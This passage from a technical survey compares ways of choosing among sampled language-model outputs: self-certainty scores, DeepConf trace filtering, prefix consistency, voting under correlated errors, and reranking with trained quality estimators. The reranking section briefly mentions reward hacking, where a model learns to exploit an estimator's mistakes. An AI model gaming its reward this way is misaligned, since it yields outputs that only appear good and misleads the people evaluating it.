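P(true) requires an extra prompt for each sample. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, propose a score that uses only the probabilities the model computes while writing. It measures how far each next-token distribution is from uniform, in which all V tokens in the vocabulary are equally probable:

C = −(1/V) Σ ln(V × p(v)), over every token v in the vocabulary

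This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model's distribution from the uniform one. It is zero when all tokens are equally probable and grows as the distribution becomes more uneven. The self-certainty of an output is the average of C over its tokens.

Each token in the vocabulary counts equally in the sum, so very improbable tokens have the most influence. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 score 0.43, while 0.7, 0.28, 0.01 and 0.01 score 1.32, although the top token is equally probable and the second token is more probable. Changing the last two probabilities to 0.019 and 0.001 raises the score again, to 1.74, although entropy hardly changes, falling from 1.01 to 0.99 bits. In a real vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, the score depends mostly on how low the probabilities are for tokens that the model would almost never write.

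Kang and colleagues give two reasons to prefer self-certainty to average log probability. In their tests with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, self-certainty was largely unrelated to response length, while the other scores tended to be higher for longer responses. Average log probability also gave high scores to responses that never reached an answer, many of them repetitive, while self-certainty gave them low scores.

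Self-certainty can pick a single response, or it can weight a vote. To avoid problems of scale, Kang and colleagues use only the order of the scores. The response ranked r among N gets

votes = (N − r + 1)^p

With p = 0 this is a plain vote, and with a very large p the top response always wins. In the example with five samples, the two answers of 15 rank first and second. With p = 0.7, they get 5.7 votes against 4.8 for the answers of 12, but with p = 0.3 they lose 3.1 to 3.6.

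Across three sets of maths problems and one about predicting the output of programs, Llama's average accuracy was 47.9% when a program took the first usable answer and 52.7% when it took the one with the highest self-certainty. A plain vote reached 56.2%, and the best rank-weighted vote reached 56.5%. Most of the improvement therefore came from agreement, and adding confidence to the vote raised accuracy by about a third of a point. Even that gain is slightly overstated, because the best of four values of p was chosen using the same questions.

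How a program combines the scores can matter far more. On the MATH problems, choosing the answer with the highest average self-certainty gave 46.9% accuracy with 8 samples but only 32.9% with 64. A plain vote over the same 64 samples gave 63.4%. An average ignores how often an answer occurs, so a wrong answer that occurs once can beat a right answer that occurs 40 times, and more samples give more chances for this to happen. Adding up each answer's scores instead gave 63.5%.

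Self-certainty is more clearly useful where voting is impossible. On a code-writing test, choosing the most self-certain of several programs beat greedy decoding for both models tested, and results improved with more samples.

*Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (Li, Zenn and colleagues, April 2026) reports a similarly small gain from weighting votes by self-certainty, using a Qwen2.5 model with only half a billion parameters. With eight samples per question on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, weighting raised accuracy from 31.6% to 32.2%. On the more general MMLU-Pro questions, it lowered accuracy from 16.2% to 14.7%. Reducing the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.6 raised the accuracy of the plain vote to 41.3% on GSM8K and 17.8% on MMLU-Pro, so for a model this small it makes sense to adjust the sampling settings before the vote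 weights.

Li and colleagues also replaced random sampling with a search that never produces the same text twice. With one common set of limits on which tokens the model may use, this raised the small model's GSM8K accuracy from 38.7% to 44.4%. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the gain was less than half a percentage point.

### Filtering traces by their weakest part

A reasoning trace can run to tens of thousands of tokens, and an average over all of them can hide a short stretch where the reasoning went wrong. DeepConf, the method in *Deep Think with Confidence*, looks for such stretches. Its score for a single token is the average surprisal, in natural logs, of the k most probable tokens at that step:

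C = −(1/k) Σ ln p(v), over the top k tokens v

When k covers the whole vocabulary, this score differs from a token's self-certainty only by a constant. A small k can change the order. With k = 2, the four-token distributions above score 1.33 and 0.81, so the first now counts as more confident because its second most likely token is less probable.

DeepConf averages the token scores over a sliding window, typically of 2,048 tokens. It then rates the whole trace by its lowest window average, the mean of its lowest 10% of window averages, or the average over its last 2,048 tokens, where the model reaches its conclusion. It keeps the top 10% or 90% of traces and takes a confidence-weighted vote among them.

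Fu and colleagues sampled 512 traces per question and averaged the results over 64 repetitions. The table shows accuracy on two maths competitions, the AIME and the Harvard–MIT tournament (HMMT). For the last column, they measured confidence at the end of each trace and kept the top 10%, about 51 traces.

| Model and test | One trace | Plain vote | Filtered vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 76.9% | 82.3% | 87.4% |
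| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 58.1% | 69.6% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 71.7% | 80.1% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 51.9% | 63.3% | 62.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 91.8% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 78.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

This filter beat the plain vote in 11 of the 14 combinations of model and test and lost in the other three. The average gain was 5.5 points for DeepSeek-8B but about half a point for the other two models. Each of these competitions has 30 problems, so the rise from 97.0% to 99.9% is less than one problem. Weighting votes by average confidence without a filter changed almost nothing, so nearly all the gains came from discarding traces. Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to wrong answers given with high confidence and recommend keeping 90% of the traces as a safer choice, though this usually brings little improvement.

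DeepConf can also save computation. Its online version uses 16 complete traces to set a confidence threshold. It then abandons any new trace as soon as the confidence of a window falls below the threshold, and stops sampling once one answer has 95% of the weighted vote. On AIME 2025, this cut GPT-OSS-120B's tokens by 84.7% compared with a plain vote over 512 traces, and accuracy was 97.9% instead of 97.1%. Across the models and four competitions, the strict threshold saved 44% to 85% of tokens, with accuracy between 0.9 points lower and 7.8 points higher. Part of the saving comes from stopping when the answers agree, which doesn't require confidence scores.

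### Tests of confidence-weighted voting in 2026

Later studies disagree about how much DeepConf helps. In *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026), a method based on how confidence changes during a trace beat plain voting by 5.4% on average and the filtered version of DeepConf by 1.7%, so DeepConf also clearly beat plain voting. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that DeepConf's scores barely changed the result of the vote with 128 traces per question. Keeping only the top 10% of traces worked less well than in the original study, probably because it left about 13 traces to vote instead of 51. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) reports success rates of 43.8% for the best version of DeepConf and 43.2% for a plain vote on tasks that involve operating websites.

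Filtering traces before a vote improves accuracy only on questions where it changes which answer wins. In *Believe Your Model* (2026), a related filter raised the average share of correct traces among those counted in the vote from 69% to 80% for one DeepSeek model. But on a question where 80% of the traces were already correct, the plain vote would have chosen the right answer without the filter.

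*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026) directly measures whether scores separate right from wrong traces for the same problem, using five reasoning models on three maths competitions and a set of science problems. The table shows the average AUROC over these four tests, where 0.5 is chance.

| Score | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B | Nemotron3-30B | Nemotron2-9B | Ministral3-14B |
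|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| DeepConf, end of trace | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| P(true) | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Prefix consistency | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.72 |

For Ministral3-14B, self-certainty and DeepConf were well below chance, so wrong traces tended to have higher scores than right ones. Weighting votes by such a score tends to favor wrong answers. It is therefore risky to assume that a score that worked for one model will work for another.

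The last row shows Iwase and colleagues' own method, which cuts off each trace after three-quarters of its length and has the model finish it again. Right answers reappear more often than wrong ones. For GPT-OSS-120B on the science problems, the rates are 66% and 22%. The method gives more weight to an answer that appears both times than to one that appears once, and the strongest version gives it eight times as much.

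When there are only two possible answers, this weighting can let the right answer win even if the model gives it less than half the time. If the two attempts disagree, each answer gets the same weight and they cancel out, so only repeated answers affect the result. Suppose right answers reappear 60% of the time and wrong ones 20%. If the model is right with probability π, the right answer wins a large vote when 0.6π > 0.2(1 − π), that is, when π is above 25%, whereas a plain vote requires π to be above 50%.

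Iwase and colleagues report that the method needed a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens than plain voting to get almost all the benefit of a large vote. It helped little when a single sample was already almost as accurate as a large plain vote. The method needs only text, so it also works with models that don't provide probabilities, as long as the user can see the reasoning and have the model continue it.

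### When the samples share a mistake

Agreement is good evidence only if the samples tend to make different mistakes. Suppose one model has a 60% chance of being right on every question, and its wrong answers vary. Taking the most common answer from a large number of samples gets every question right. A second model gives the same answer each time it is asked a question, and is right on 60% of questions. A single sample is right 60% of the time for both models, but voting improves only the first model's accuracy.

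Reinforcement learning can move a model towards the second case. Williams, Tureci and Narasimhan (2026), in *Adapter Thickets*, trained four chat models on 2,000 maths problems with a reward for right answers. They then took a vote over 160 answers to each problem in five test sets. As an alternative, they split the training problems among 16 copies of each model, trained each copy only on its share, and took ten answers from each copy for the vote.

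| Model | Change in single-answer accuracy | Vote, original model | Vote, trained model | Vote, 16 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | +7.3 points | 51.3% | 51.6% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | +1.0 | 63.8% | 59.0% | 64.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | +0.7 | 69.5% | 67.8% | 69.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | +9.7 | 55.6% | 51.5% | 57.0% |

Training on all the problems made single answers more accurate for every model but made the vote worse for three of the four. The results varied considerably between the three training runs, with a standard deviation of about five points for the trained 3-billion-parameter model. However, errors became steadily more correlated during training in all four models, which supports the explanation. Increasing the number of votes from 16 to 160 raised the trained models' accuracy by an average of 3.8 points, compared with 6.5 for the original models.

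Williams and colleagues kept only the answers with the highest average log probability before voting, and used other problems from the same set to choose how many to keep. Filtering added about half a point for the original models and for the separately trained copies, but only 0.01 points for the fully trained ones. Confidence is unlikely to correct a vote if nearly all the samples give the same wrong answer, because the few that disagree would need extremely large weights to win.

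### Reranking with a trained estimator

A trained quality estimator scores each candidate separately, so it can choose one that most others disagree with. It can also give every candidate a low score, which suggests that none is good. Kang and colleagues note that properly trained reward models, which score answers in chat and maths, can outperform voting. But they often need about as many parameters as the model that writes the answers, and can become unreliable on new kinds of text.

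Picking the candidate with the highest score tends to favor candidates that the estimator has overrated. Suppose the candidates' true quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the estimator adds an independent, normally distributed error with the same standard deviation. The table shows what to expect from the highest-scoring candidate.

| Candidates | Estimated quality of the winner | True quality of the winner |
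|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

Half of the apparent improvement is error, however long the list is. The true quality still rises in this case because the errors are random. An estimator that consistently makes the same mistake can do serious harm. If one candidate in 100 has a flaw that the estimator rates as excellent, a list of ten has a 10% chance of containing at least one such candidate, and a list of 100 has a 63% chance. A longer list then makes a bad choice more likely while the estimated quality keeps rising. When a model learns to exploit such mistakes during training, researchers call it reward hacking.

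Human judgements suggest that translation estimators miss some differences in quality. Professional raters in the *QE4PE* study found that the corrected biomedical translations were better, but XCOMET's scores did not reflect the improvement, so XCOMET could not have reliably picked the better versions. COMET Kiwi's weak results on single segments at WMT suggest that reranking with it may favour text that merely looks like a good translation.

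The estimator used to choose the candidates can't provide a fair evaluation of the result, and a related estimator may have the same errors. Minimum Bayes risk decoding has the same weakness if it compares candidates with a trained metric, because it then selects outputs that the metric tends to score too highly. It is safer to have people compare the selected outputs with ordinary ones, without knowing which are which, and to do this for both a short and a long list of candidates.

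### Cost and access

| Method | Access needed | Computation beyond N outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum Bayes risk | Text | One comparison for each pair of outputs |
| Plain vote | Text with comparable answers | Almost none |
| Vote with P(true) | Probability of one token | About 20 prompt tokens and one new token per output |
| Self-certainty | Probabilities of all tokens at every step | Almost none |
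| DeepConf | Probabilities of the top few tokens at every step | Almost none, and less in total if traces stop early |
| Prefix consistency | Text, and the ability to continue a partial trace | About a quarter more tokens |
| Trained estimator | Text, and labelled data for training | One run of the estimator per output |

When answers are easy to compare, a plain vote is a good starting point, since it provided most of the gain in these studies. Before adding confidence weights, a user can take a few hundred questions with known answers, sample several responses to each, and check how often right responses score higher than wrong ones to the same question. If the rate is 50%, the score is no better than chance and can be left out. For translations and other open-ended text, minimum Bayes risk decoding with a simple measure of difference needs no probabilities or labels, and is a baseline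 that a trained estimator should beat in human ratings.
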